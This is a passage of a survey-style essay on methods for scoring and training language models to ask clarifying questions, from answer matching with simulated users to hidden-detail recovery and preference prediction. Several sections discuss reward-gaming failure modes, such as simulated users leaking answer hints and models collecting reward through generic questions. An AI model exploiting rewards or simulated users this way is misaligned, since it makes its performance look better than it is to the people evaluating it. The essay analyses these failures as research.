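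The list of answers also fixes the number of users, and the score is a share of that number. Even for factual queries, the number depends on how hard annotators look. AmbigQA's annotators searched for further readings and found 2.6 times as many answers to ambiguous queries as NQ-Open had. A list of the dates of England's queens can still be complete because there have been a finite number of them, but it is always possible to add to a list of possible poems, and each addition would change the score of every clarifying question.

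Next, the simulated user has to reply as someone who expects a particular answer, so it works out from that answer what the person must have meant. One test query asks how many Starbucks there are around the world. The model asked which date the user meant, and the four simulated users each chose the end of a different year: 2018, 2004, 2016 and 2017. Presumably nobody who types that query wants the figure for 2004. The simulated user that chose it inferred the year from the number in its instructions, 4,962.

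Working backwards from the answer is good enough for many factual queries, because the answer nearly determines how the user meant the question, but a poem doesn't determine what its reader wanted. Suppose the simulated user is given a rhyming poem about the sister's garden that doesn't mention her dog. It will say yes if asked whether the poem should rhyme and no if asked whether to include the dog, although the real user may not care about rhyme and might love to see the dog included. If the model asks what the sister is like when she is angry, the simulated user can't answer from the poem, and the method counts an unanswered question as a failure.

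Finally, a program compares the output with the expected answer. No new poem will match an existing one word for word, so every clarifying question scores 0. Answering directly also scores 0, and ties go to the direct answer, so a model trained this way would learn never to ask about a poem, however little information it had. Scoring by likelihood avoids the ties, since the user's reply can make one particular poem more probable, but it would favour asking for the poem's first line over asking about the sister.

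Zhang and colleagues write that their framework needs only several annotators' expected outputs and a suitable metric to work for other tasks. For a poem, the expected outputs are hard to specify. Replacing exact match with a model judge that rates poems would fix only the metric. A judge with no information about the sister will give any well-made poem a high score, so asking about her would hardly raise the score.

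### Clarifications or hints

A simulated user who knows the answer can also hint at it in replies. Such hints might explain why asking clarifying questions raised F1 even on unambiguous queries (from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2). Zhang and colleagues interpret this rise as a benefit of asking.

Their interpretation is plausible, because a query that is clear to annotators may still confuse a small model. When Llama 2 answered directly, it gave a 2010 release date for *Sea of Monsters*. The first film in that series came out in 2010, so the model may have mixed up the two. If so, a reply that identified the film would clear up the confusion, as a clarification should.

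But the reply in that case revealed the year. Another query was how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The model asked which islands the user meant, and the simulated user replied that it meant all the "islands and islets" of the country. Few people would mention islets here unless they had seen the expected answer, which was "607 islands and islet". The model then gave exactly that answer, whereas it had said 600 when it answered without asking for clarification.

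The researchers' filter misses "islets", just as it misses "2013". Such hints are likely because the simulated user is instructed to indicate the expected answer without including it in the reply. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) used a very similar instruction to produce hints that would "guide the learner towards the correct answer without revealing it". A model judge then checked whether those hints gave away too much, which is a broader test than searching for the exact answer.

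A comparison with the ordinary reward model, which scored questions without any simulated reply, lends the hint explanation some support. For all three models, the advantage of answer matching over it was larger on the unambiguous queries, which have no readings to distinguish:

| Model | Advantage on unambiguous queries (F1 points) | Advantage on ambiguous queries (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
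| Llama 3 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma | 6.8 | 2.9 |

This isn't conclusive, because a model that misreads clear queries would also gain from honest replies. A second attempt might also help whatever the reply is. One query was about the release date of the film *God's Not Dead 3*, and the model asked which of three instalments the user meant. The reply printed in the paper, perhaps by mistake, is about the release date "on all platforms" and doesn't identify an instalment. The final answer was still correct, while the direct answer was three days off. A different model gave the final answers, which might explain part of the improvement.

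Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the model's questions the same and varying what the simulated user knows. For unambiguous queries, each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains over direct answers:

| What the simulated user knows | If replies correct misreadings | If replies contain hints | If any second attempt helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected answer | Gain | Gain | Gain |
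| Only what the query means | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| Nothing, so it repeats the query | No gain | No gain | Gain |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues already use a simulated user close to the one in the second row. Its instructions contain the intended reading and some background text, and it must dismiss a question as irrelevant if it can't answer from these. The background could still contain the answer, so a strict test would have to remove it.

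*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers another check, designed for hints about images. It tests whether models that see neither the image nor the question choose better among the answer options with the hint than without it. Similarly, the reply "2013" would be enough to choose between 7 August 2013 and 26 March 2010 without knowing the query. The check works only for unambiguous queries, because when a query is ambiguous, a good reply should point to one of the answers.

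Leaks also occur in benchmarks where models translate requests into database queries. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated users sometimes revealed parts of the correct query. In its design, a model first classifies each clarifying question as about a listed ambiguity, about another part of the correct query, or improper. The simulated user then writes a reply of the kind permitted for that type of question. This should reduce leaks, but it requires even more ground truth, namely a correct query and a list of everything unclear in the request, which nobody could draw up for a poem.

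*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) compared models that asked a clarifying question with models that were given the intended meaning from the start. If the models that asked had done better, the replies would have to contain something beyond the meaning. Models that received a relevant reply were slightly less accurate, by less than 3 points on average, so there was no sign that the replies leaked much extra information.

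### Reference questions and labels

To avoid judging the final output, researchers can compare the model's question with a reference question that someone wrote for the same request, treating the reference question as the ground truth. For *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) had five people write one question each for 6,425 everyday moral situations. More than one person wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. For "tipping people decently", one person asked what the people had done, another asked whether the tipper could afford it, and others asked about the service. A model that asks about money isn't wrong just because the reference question is about service. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore had people rate the questions.

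The training reward needed neither a reference question nor a correct answer. For each question, a model generated one answer that would strengthen the usual moral verdict and one that would weaken it. The reward was the difference between the verdicts another model, Delphi, gave in the two cases. If someone offers a cup of coffee, asking who it is for scores well, because it could be for a colleague or a toddler. Raters could think of both kinds of answer for 44% of the trained model's questions, compared with 34% before reinforcement learning.

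One version wrote many questions and picked the one with the largest difference. Its average difference was higher (0.259 against 0.191), but raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions, so pushing the measure higher did not produce better questions. Applied to poems, the same idea would favour questions whose answers lead to very different poems, such as whether every line should start with the same letter, even if few users would care about the answer.

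*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) scores a model's question against a reference in two ways. A model judge checks whether the question concerns the one missing aspect that the dataset labels as correct, and a program measures how close its meaning is to that of the reference question. If the label for "Give me some gift ideas" were the budget, asking who the gift is for would score 0 on the first measure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic metrics capture usefulness poorly, so they also had people compare questions from different models. People more often declared a tie when the competing model was strong, because both questions seemed about equally useful.

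One method builds its training data from disagreement among models instead of human labels. Five models answer the same request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups measures how unclear the request is. If one of the five answers differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.45. A clarifying question's gain is the amount by which a simulated reply to it reduces the entropy, and the question with the largest gain counts as the best. This is sensible for factual requests, but five models would write five different poems both before and after a reply. If the program put each poem in its own group, the entropy would be 1.61 both times, and every question would have a gain of 0.

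Other evaluations check only whether a model asks when it should. For *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021), annotators rated in advance how much each request needed clarification, from 1 (little or none) to 4. "What is average charitable donation?" received a 1, although the user might want the figure per person or per household, and for any country. The annotators agreed well with each other (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement doesn't show what a particular user needs. Two people could type the same request for a poem when one wants two lines for a birthday card in the next five minutes and the other wants something to read at their sister's funeral. A single label would be wrong for one of them.

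A model can also score well on such labels by always asking for clarification. In the test set of IN3, the collection of vague and clear tasks, 88% of requests are labeled "needs clarification". A program that always asked would have an accuracy of 88.0% and an F1 of 93.6, both higher than the 87.0% and 92.6 of the model that Yang and colleagues trained.

### Right answers after poor questions

Even when a correct answer exists, getting it doesn't prove that the question was good. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. They then replayed the finished games turn by turn. In one version, the replay starts with 405 equally likely candidates and updates their probabilities after every answer. Each question is scored by the share of the remaining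 uncertainty it could be expected to remove, whether or not the player won. In a check on 200 pairs of questions, a person who did not know the target preferred the higher-scoring question 76.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues point out that a model can guess correctly after weak questions or fail after informative ones. Suppose the target is equally likely to be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. "Can it swim?" removes no uncertainty, but a random guess afterwards is right one time in four. "Is it a bird or a mammal?" removes half the uncertainty, but a guess afterwards is wrong half the time. If two players each ask one of these questions and then guess, the player who asked "Can it swim?" will be right and the other wrong in 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of games, and scoring any of those games by correct answers would rate the useless question higher.

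Averaging over all four targets removes this luck, because the first question then leads to one correct guess and the second to two. Zhang and colleagues' average over users has the same effect, but it requires the full list of answers and can't correct for a model that makes poor use of what it learns. When Huang and colleagues gave the same finished dialogues to several models, the stronger ones identified the target more often. A question's score therefore depends partly on which model answers afterwards.

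Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found a similar result with questions about financial reports. After fine-tuning, two small models correctly chose to ask on about 70% of ambiguous turns. Even on those turns, they reached the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time. The models probably asked the wrong question in some of the failures and misused the reply in others, but the final accuracy doesn't separate the two.

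A model can also answer correctly without the missing information. On MediQ, a benchmark of medical cases, Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model got 58% to 69% of answers right from incomplete case descriptions, without asking anything. With the full descriptions it got 86% to 91%, so even perfect questions could add only 22 to 28 points.

An alternative measure, final sufficiency, ignores the model's answer and checks whether the information the model gathered allows only one answer. This is a better test of the questions, but it works only for problems where one can prove what follows from the facts. It would not work for a request such as a poem about the user's sister, because many poems would still be possible however much the model learned about her.

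Informative questions and correct answers tend to go together. In *GuessingGame* (2025), more informative questions were consistently associated with shorter games and greater accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B won 39.4% of games under ordinary prompting and 97.4% when it had to ask open-ended questions. So final answers are a reasonable guide to which model asks better questions on average, but they are less reliable for comparing two individual questions, as preference training does.

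### Whether the skill transfers

Researchers can train on tasks with known answers while accepting that other tasks, such as writing a poem, have no right answer. They can argue that a model which learns to ask about dates or diagnoses will ask better questions elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on IN3 and tested it on CLAMBER, a different benchmark of vague queries. The share of its questions that concerned the labelled aspect rose from 33% to 56%. Its accuracy in deciding whether to ask hardly changed on CLAMBER (54.9% to 56.0%, with chance at 50%), but rose from 61.4% to 74.4% on a third benchmark. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026), a model with extra training on language games asked slightly more informative questions in one version of a city-guessing game.

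These tests all have a hidden fact or a labelled gap, so they show transfer between similar tasks. A model could plausibly still notice that something is missing and use the reply when the task has no right answer. It is less likely to learn which missing details matter to a particular person, because in training the known answer determines which details matter. For example, practice with dates teaches a model to ask "Which one?", but the best question about the poem might ask for a story about the sister.

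Besides, to find out whether the skill has transferred to poems, researchers would have to score questions about poems. Transfer could justify training on known answers, but evaluation would still need another standard. The scoring formula itself can stay almost the same, with each user's own judgement in place of exact match:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} U_i(\hat{y}_i)$$

Here $U_i(\hat{y}_i)$ is how good the output is for user *i*, and *k* is now the number of people in the sample, not the number of possible answers. Exact match is the special case in which $U_i$ is 1 for one text and 0 for every other. For the poem, $U_i$ must be high for many different poems and low for others that are just as well written, such as a solemn poem for a sister who can't stand solemnity. It also has to reflect what this particular user wants, because under a general standard of good poetry,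 what the model learned about the sister wouldn't affect the score.

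## Scoring a question by how much of the unsaid it recovers

Someone who asks for a poem for their sister may already know that it should mention her dog, fit on a card and not be solemn, but not say so. Hundreds of poems could meet these three wishes, and a judge can check any poem against them without a list of every acceptable one. On this view, a clarifying question is good if it brings out something the user wanted but hadn't said.

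The score now depends on the list of unstated details rather than on one particular poem, which removes the main difficulty with matching answers. Users don't normally supply such a list, so researchers take a complete specification and hide part of it. Zhao and colleagues did this with exam questions, but they still had a correct answer to check at the end. A picture or a lesson plan has no single correct answer, so the score has to be based entirely on the hidden details.

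### Hiding part of a description

M R and colleagues built their training around pictures. They started from DOCCI, a collection of photographs for which people have written very detailed descriptions, and put each description through these steps:

1. A language model splits the description into single facts. It gives each fact a yes-or-no check and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the image would change if the fact were different.
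2. A program picks between 1 and 15 of these facts to hide, choosing those with higher weights more often.
3. A model rewrites the remaining facts as a request of one to three sentences that gives no hint of the hidden ones.
4. The assistant asks its questions one at a time. The simulated user has the whole description but answers only what the assistant asks. If a question is open-ended, it replies "Ask me about one specific thing." If the description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference.
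5. The assistant writes a full description for an image generator, and a model judge applies the check for each hidden detail to that text.

The researchers kept only descriptions with at least 20 facts, which left 479 of the original 2,000, and trained on 290 of those. The score is the recovered utility:

$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

Here *H* is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the weight of detail *i*, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the assistant's final description *y* passes the check for that detail and 0 if it doesn't.

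One request from the test set describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight details:

| Hidden detail | Weight |
|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 |
| The sky behind it is blue | 0.7 |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 |
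| The sign is weathered | 0.6 |
| The birds sit apart from each other | 0.6 |
| There is a tree | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 5.4. If the assistant finds out about the horse and buggy, the sky and the tree, it has recovered (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 5.4 = 0.39 of what was missing. With equal weights, the figure would be 3/8, or 0.375. M R and colleagues used equal weights for the training reward and their main results.

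The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained with a variant of GRPO. It held 32 conversations about each request, and training subtracted the average reward of the 32 from each conversation's reward. This cancels out easy guesses. If the assistant always writes that the sky is blue, the guess adds 1/8 to every reward and 1/8 to the average, so it has no effect. The remaining differences in reward come mostly from the questions and partly from luck. As in reward-weighted fine-tuning, training still reinforces a pointless question if it appears in a good conversation.

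Scoring only at the end gives credit to questions that help by leading to useful later ones. For example, the assistant can't sensibly ask which way the buggy faces until it has learned that there is a buggy. The questions' total value of information is the final recovery minus what the assistant would have recovered without asking. That baseline doesn't depend on the questions, so training for final recovery also maximises their total value, provided the assistant makes good use of the replies.

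### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the assistant on 78 new images. It could ask either no questions or exactly as many as there were hidden details. The table shows the percentage of hidden details it recovered when the simulated user was willing to answer everything:

| Assistant | No questions | One per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6 | 78.2 |
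| Trained with impatient users | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Asking questions raised the untrained model's score by 13 percentage points and that of the model trained with patient users by 65. The first column shows that the model trained with patient users guessed no better than before training. Its gain must therefore come from the conversation, not from learning what photographs usually contain.

Some of the gain came from asking for more at once. With the number of questions fixed, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer on average. M R and colleagues also found that the simulated user revealed two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers to the model trained with patient users, although its instructions allowed only one. The assistant had asked specifically for just 18% of the details it received. For 81% it had only named the topic, and the remaining 1% came unasked.

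M R and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant was not simply exploiting the simulated user. That seems fair, but asking what should be in the background leaves the person answering to do most of the work. Questions can also easily become too generic. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal even in reply to generic questions, the model tends to collect the reward without learning to clarify. They trained with a simulated user that gave information only when a question was specific and relevant.

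In another test, M R and colleagues let the assistant decide when to stop, with a limit of twice the number of hidden details. Both trained versions then asked too few questions to recover everything, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is not very surprising, because the assistant never practised stopping in training, where it kept asking until it had used up its questions or the user quit. A real user might not have minded, since one question per hidden detail is a sensible target only if every detail is worth asking about, and some, such as how far apart the birds are, may not be.

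The impatient simulated user could quit at any point and would answer about two thirds of the questions on average. The researchers hoped that training with this user would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. But even when the test users were impatient too, the model trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. When the assistant could also decide to stop, the figures were 57.7% and 61.9%. The equal weights may be partly responsible. They gave the assistant no reason to ask about the horse and buggy before the birds, so it could only learn to start with questions that were likely to uncover something. Training with patient users also rewards such questions.

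### A trial with the photograph in view

M R and colleagues then tested two models with people, the untrained model and the one trained with patient users, in a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping when they chose. The system then generated a single image. Each participant did three rounds with each model, and the researchers promised a bonus for close matches.

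They measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text or image so that similar content gets similar numbers. For each round, they calculated how much closer the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request. Similarity rose by 0.0160 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one. The difference is statistically clear, but nobody rated the images, so it is hard to know whether people would notice it.

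One measure gave the opposite result. With both models, the assistant's final description was less similar to the photograph than the participant's own request was, though the drop in similarity was smaller with the trained model. M R and colleagues suggest that this measure may be sensitive to text length.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
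| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |

Participants answered fewer questions with the trained model, but after adjustment its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. Rounds with the same number of answers took about the same time with either model, so participants saved time by stopping sooner. They may have stopped because they felt they had said enough, or because long questions tired them. The closer matches support the first explanation, but the study didn't collect participants' ratings of effort.

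The photograph let the researchers measure how closely an image matched it, but it also gave participants a reference that most people who want a picture don't have. Participants could look at the photograph to answer a question such as which way a buggy faces. Someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast may not care what wood the table is made of, or may make up an answer because the assistant asked. They may also prefer an unexpected image to the one they had imagined, which the trial's measure would count as a worse result.

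The trial is still good evidence about people who know what they want. Participants left out details even though they could look at the photograph the whole time, and the trained assistant was better at drawing those details out. An art director briefing an illustrator is in a similar position. M R and colleagues acknowledge that other users may change their preferences along the way, accept some variation, or want the assistant to make some of the decisions.

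### Rewarding any hidden sentence

A simpler reward is based only on what each question uncovers, not on the final product. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied Twenty Questions) used it for writing tasks, such as lesson plans, supplied by professionals in 25 fields. Each task has an objective, some input facts, a procedure and a specification of what the document should contain. The assistant sees only the objective and the facts, while the simulated user sees all four.

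For every question, the simulated user picks the sentences it would need to answer. The question scores 1 if at least one of those sentences comes from the hidden text, and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues considered scoring the finished document instead but rejected this as impractical. The documents are long, and the reference doesn't cover everything a good document might contain. Useful questions are also rare early in training, so the model would learn little from most scores about which questions to ask. They report no attempt to test this argument by training that way. M R and colleagues later trained a model by scoring the finished text, but their texts were at most 180 words long and each hidden detail was checked separately, so recovering even one more detail raised the score.

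The simpler reward did improve the documents. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to ask up to five questions, then had GPT-4o write the document. The documents met 65% of the requirements in the hidden specification, compared with 50% when the untrained Qwen asked the questions and 51% when GPT-4o did. Fine-tuning Qwen on example conversations written by a model lowered its score from 50% to 46%.

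But the reward is crude, because a question that uncovers one minor sentence earns as much as one that uncovers ten important ones, and the formula lets the model earn the reward again for a sentence it has already uncovered. The reward can also favour odd questions. When the task was a maths plan for seven-year-olds, the trained model asked the user how it could "create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the class. A teacher might well reply that this was what they wanted help with. But the simulated user has a professional's procedure to draw on, so it can answer, and the question can earn the full reward.

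Huang and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem, that sensible questions score nothing if they ask about something outside the hidden text. They therefore had three annotators compare their model's questions with those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, on 30 tasks. The annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. They had been told to favour questions that would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session, which is a different quality from recovering what the user left unsaid.

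Rewarding recovery doesn't always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested it with agents that use software tools for tasks such as bookings, adding a bonus for recovering a missing value to the existing reward for completing the task. The bonus affected the reward in only 2% to 7% of the groups of attempts compared during training, and success on new tasks didn't change. When the missing item was an identifier that the user would normally give, the agent already asked for it 76% of the time, but it had trouble knowing which requirement of the task was still open.

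### Rewarding the fall in uncertainty

Counting hidden details gives a predictable detail the same weight as a surprising one. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a question by how much uncertainty its answer removes. Its users wanted scientific diagrams, which the researchers described by a fixed set of attributes such as layout, colours and the number of components. The researchers worked out how often each attribute took each value in 1,000 published diagrams, and used these frequencies as the assistant's probabilities before it asks anything.

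The uncertainty about attribute *i* is its entropy, measured in bits:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log_2 p_i(v)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the attribute has the value *v*. Once the user has settled an attribute, its entropy is 0. The reward for a question is therefore the sum of $H_i$ over all the attributes that the answer settles.

In an invented example, half of all diagrams run from left to right, a quarter run from top to bottom and a quarter are circular. The entropy of the layout is 1.5 bits. If 95% of diagrams have a white background and the rest have a black one, the entropy of the background is 0.29 bits. A question about the layout therefore scores about five times as much as a question about the background, whereas a simple count would give each question 1.

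Sun and colleagues compared the two rewards directly. People preferred the diagrams from the entropy-trained assistant in 68% of comparisons and those from the count-trained assistant in 28%. The count-trained assistant also stopped sooner, after an average of 13.6 turns instead of 20.3, so part of its disadvantage may come from having asked less. The entropy reward does not penalize user effort, and 20 turns is a lot to ask of someone before showing them a diagram.

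The reward is also noisy. One group of training examples contains two nearly identical questions, both asking what main scientific concept the diagram should illustrate. One earned 16.83 and the other 8.21, presumably because the simulated user happened to settle more attributes in reply to the first. Training on this pair would push the model toward one wording for no good reason, although this noise should partly average out over thousands of examples.

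Sun and colleagues see it as an advantage that entropy provides weights without subjective judgment. But the weights reflect how much published diagrams differ, so they measure the uncertainty a question removes rather than its value to this user. A user who needs a black background for a dark slide cares a great deal about background color, but asking about it adds almost nothing to the score. The method also treats the attributes as independent, so the assistant may ask about something that an earlier answer has already made obvious, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

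Sun and colleagues also tried the method on fiction, with outlines of characters, settings and conflicts as the hidden specification. The trained assistant's summaries covered 77% of the outline, compared with 67% to 68% for GPT models given only instructions to ask questions. The improvement was smaller than for diagrams, which they attribute mainly to how much language models already know about stories. They add that removing uncertainty is less useful when users haven't yet decided what they want.

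Deng and colleagues measure uncertainty against a written statement of the user's true goal. Their reward is the rise in the probability that the model assigns to this text after hearing the reply:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, q, a) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here *G* is the goal text, *L* its length in tokens (the word pieces a model reads), *x* the conversation so far, *q* the question and *a* the answer. An unhelpful exchange scores about 0, and a misleading one below 0.

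In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, agents completed 15.4% of tasks without clarification and 17.8% when the trained model asked questions. When Deng and colleagues left out the subtracted second term, so that the reward was high whenever the goal was already obvious, success fell to 12.8%. With only 165 test tasks, these differences amount to a handful of tasks.

### The list is still a ground truth

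All of these methods hide something that somebody had already written down or drawn. One can object that they still rely on a ground truth and have only moved it from the answer to the specification. M R and colleagues call the description the "complete ground-truth description" of the target image in their instructions to the simulated user.

Other recent work relies on similar lists. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on vague business requests, uses a model to judge whether the agent's questions would bring out each hidden requirement. In *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), an agent has to turn a business brief into a mathematical problem, and the missing facts are "finite, benchmark-side annotations". *π-Bench* (2026) gives personal assistants tasks with hidden intents and scores the result against a checklist, many of whose items have "ground-truth-like verification logic".

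The objection is correct, but moving the ground truth is still useful. Two very different pictures of the caution sign can pass all eight checks, as could two very different poems about a sister and her dog. The list also lets a researcher separate what a question uncovered from how well the model then drew or wrote.

The more serious difficulty is that the method infers its list of what the user wants from a finished output, much as a simulated user does when it infers from a rhyming poem that its reader wanted rhyme. The description of the caution sign records what is in a photograph, and nobody ever wished for the two birds to sit apart. Some of the best questions therefore score nothing. M R and colleagues open their paper with the family at breakfast, where the details worth asking about depend on what the picture is for. Their simulated user couldn't answer a question about that, because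 the description of a photograph doesn't normally include its purpose. It would reply that it had no preference, and the assistant would have used up a question.

Researchers could also get the list without a finished output, by asking people to write down what they want before they see anything and then hiding part of what they wrote. A company that commissions software often has such a list, and for that client, recovering it is close to what a good question should do. The method is much less useful for someone with no such list in mind, because the researcher would have to invent the wishes that the assistant is supposed to recover.

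### Details that matter to the user

Even a list of real wishes can mislead if every item counts the same. Suppose someone wants the picture of the caution sign for an article about Amish buggies on public roads, and cares only that the sign shows a horse and buggy. If one assistant finds out only this, and another finds out about the outline, the sky, the tree and the birds, the second gets the higher score.

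| Details recovered | Equal weights | Weights from the language model | This user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and buggy | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Outline, sky, tree, birds | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |

M R and colleagues present their results as robust because their importance weights and equal weights gave nearly the same scores (the correlation was at least 0.985) and ranked all their test conditions in the same order. But the language model's weights for the caution sign all lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so they could hardly change a ranking. The comparison also doesn't show that a user's own weights would agree. Their method does take some account of importance by hiding the more heavily weighted details more often, which gives the assistant more to gain from asking about them.

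Fixed importance scores have been in use for some time. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built image assistants that chose questions by both uncertainty and importance. They reasoned that in a picture of breakfast on a wooden table, the food matters more than the type of wood. M R and colleagues would expect the reverse for a furniture advertisement. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what is important, but leave this out for simplicity.

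Rubrics for judging finished responses have the same weakness. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France beats one that says Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria add to the problem by rewarding the same quality several times. In the caution sign example, an assistant that writes "a horse and buggy facing right" passes two checks with one phrase. Yang, Pan and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and compute weights from its choices. The model sees only the request and the criteria, so two people who type the same request get the same weights, even if one wants to sell the table and the other wants to sell the breakfast.

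Another option is to measure importance instead of asking a model to judge it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, did this for software bugs. They made three versions of each of 500 bug reports, leaving out different kinds of information. They then had a coding agent attempt repairs from 700 of these versions and estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages appeared most useful, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. Finally, they trained a small model to ask questions, using the measured importance as part of its reward.

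With the trained model's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs, compared with 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full report. Leaving only importance out of the reward lowered the rate to 32.0%, or 12 fewer bugs. Leaving out only the part that rewarded questions the user could answer lowered it to 24.4%, close to the rate without questions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues could measure importance because software has tests that a repair either passes or fails. Their weights therefore depend on a correct result, and they are averages over many bug reports rather than one user's priorities. A picture of a caution sign has no such tests. To measure how much the birds matter, a researcher would have to show versions with and without them to the person who asked for the picture.

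## Scoring a question by how well the response fits the person

Some researchers judge a clarifying question by whether it leads to a response that suits the person who made the request. The person who asked for a picture of a caution sign, for example, can say whether the birds matter, but can also look at the finished picture and say whether it suits them. If it does, a researcher hardly needs a list of details.

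The same words can call for different responses depending on who says them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis. This person might follow the professional tournaments or might want to improve their own serve. A report on a final would please the first reader, but even a well-written one would bore the second.

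### Predicting a person's judgments

Li and colleagues developed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person for up to five minutes and then predicts that person's judgments about new cases. They tested it on three subjects on which people differ: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address can look like. GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. Depending on the group, it made up examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions.

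Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. When the preferences were about articles, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or to cover a range of topics. In all, 388 people took part.

Everyone then judged the same kind of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. The score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues preferred this to counting correct guesses because they wanted to give credit for uncertainty, but the score does this imperfectly. If someone has a 70% chance of saying yes, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a prediction of 1 has an expected score of 0.7.

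All three kinds of question improved the predictions, although for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a statistically clear gain. Questions did better than self-written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also took speed into account. Most groups had only about 20 to 30 people, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but for articles, questions clearly did better than labelling. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less.

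The descriptions were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information, though this may be noise. People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Those who described their taste in articles rated the coverage of their descriptions at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. A list of wishes written in advance can therefore be a poor guide to what its writer will like, even though it seemed a better source of hidden details than a finished photograph.

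GATE measures fit against what the person says about new cases, and it instructed participants to follow their intuition about a case even if it contradicted their earlier answers. No oracle or annotator decides what they ought to want, which makes this the most direct measure of fit in research on clarifying questions.

This scoring method also works only for judgments that people can make quickly and in large numbers. Someone can say yes or no to twenty articles in a few minutes, but not to twenty wedding toasts. The questions could also change the judgments they are meant to predict. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often people said yes to each case after answering questions and after writing a description, and found no difference. That comparison would miss changes that cancel out, for instance if the questions made some people stricter about stealing bread and others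 more lenient.

### Training with invented people

GATE used GPT-4 as it was, with instructions to ask informative questions. Training a model to ask better ones in this way would take far more conversations than researchers can hold with real people. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, replaced the people with personas, short invented biographies. Their method goes through these steps:

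1. GPT-4 writes the personas. One of them is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes, who grew up in Croatia, likes to sail and exchanges letters with a stranger whose message she found in a bottle.
2. GPT-4 also acts as an oracle. It reads a persona and a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and writes a response of up to ten sentences for that person.
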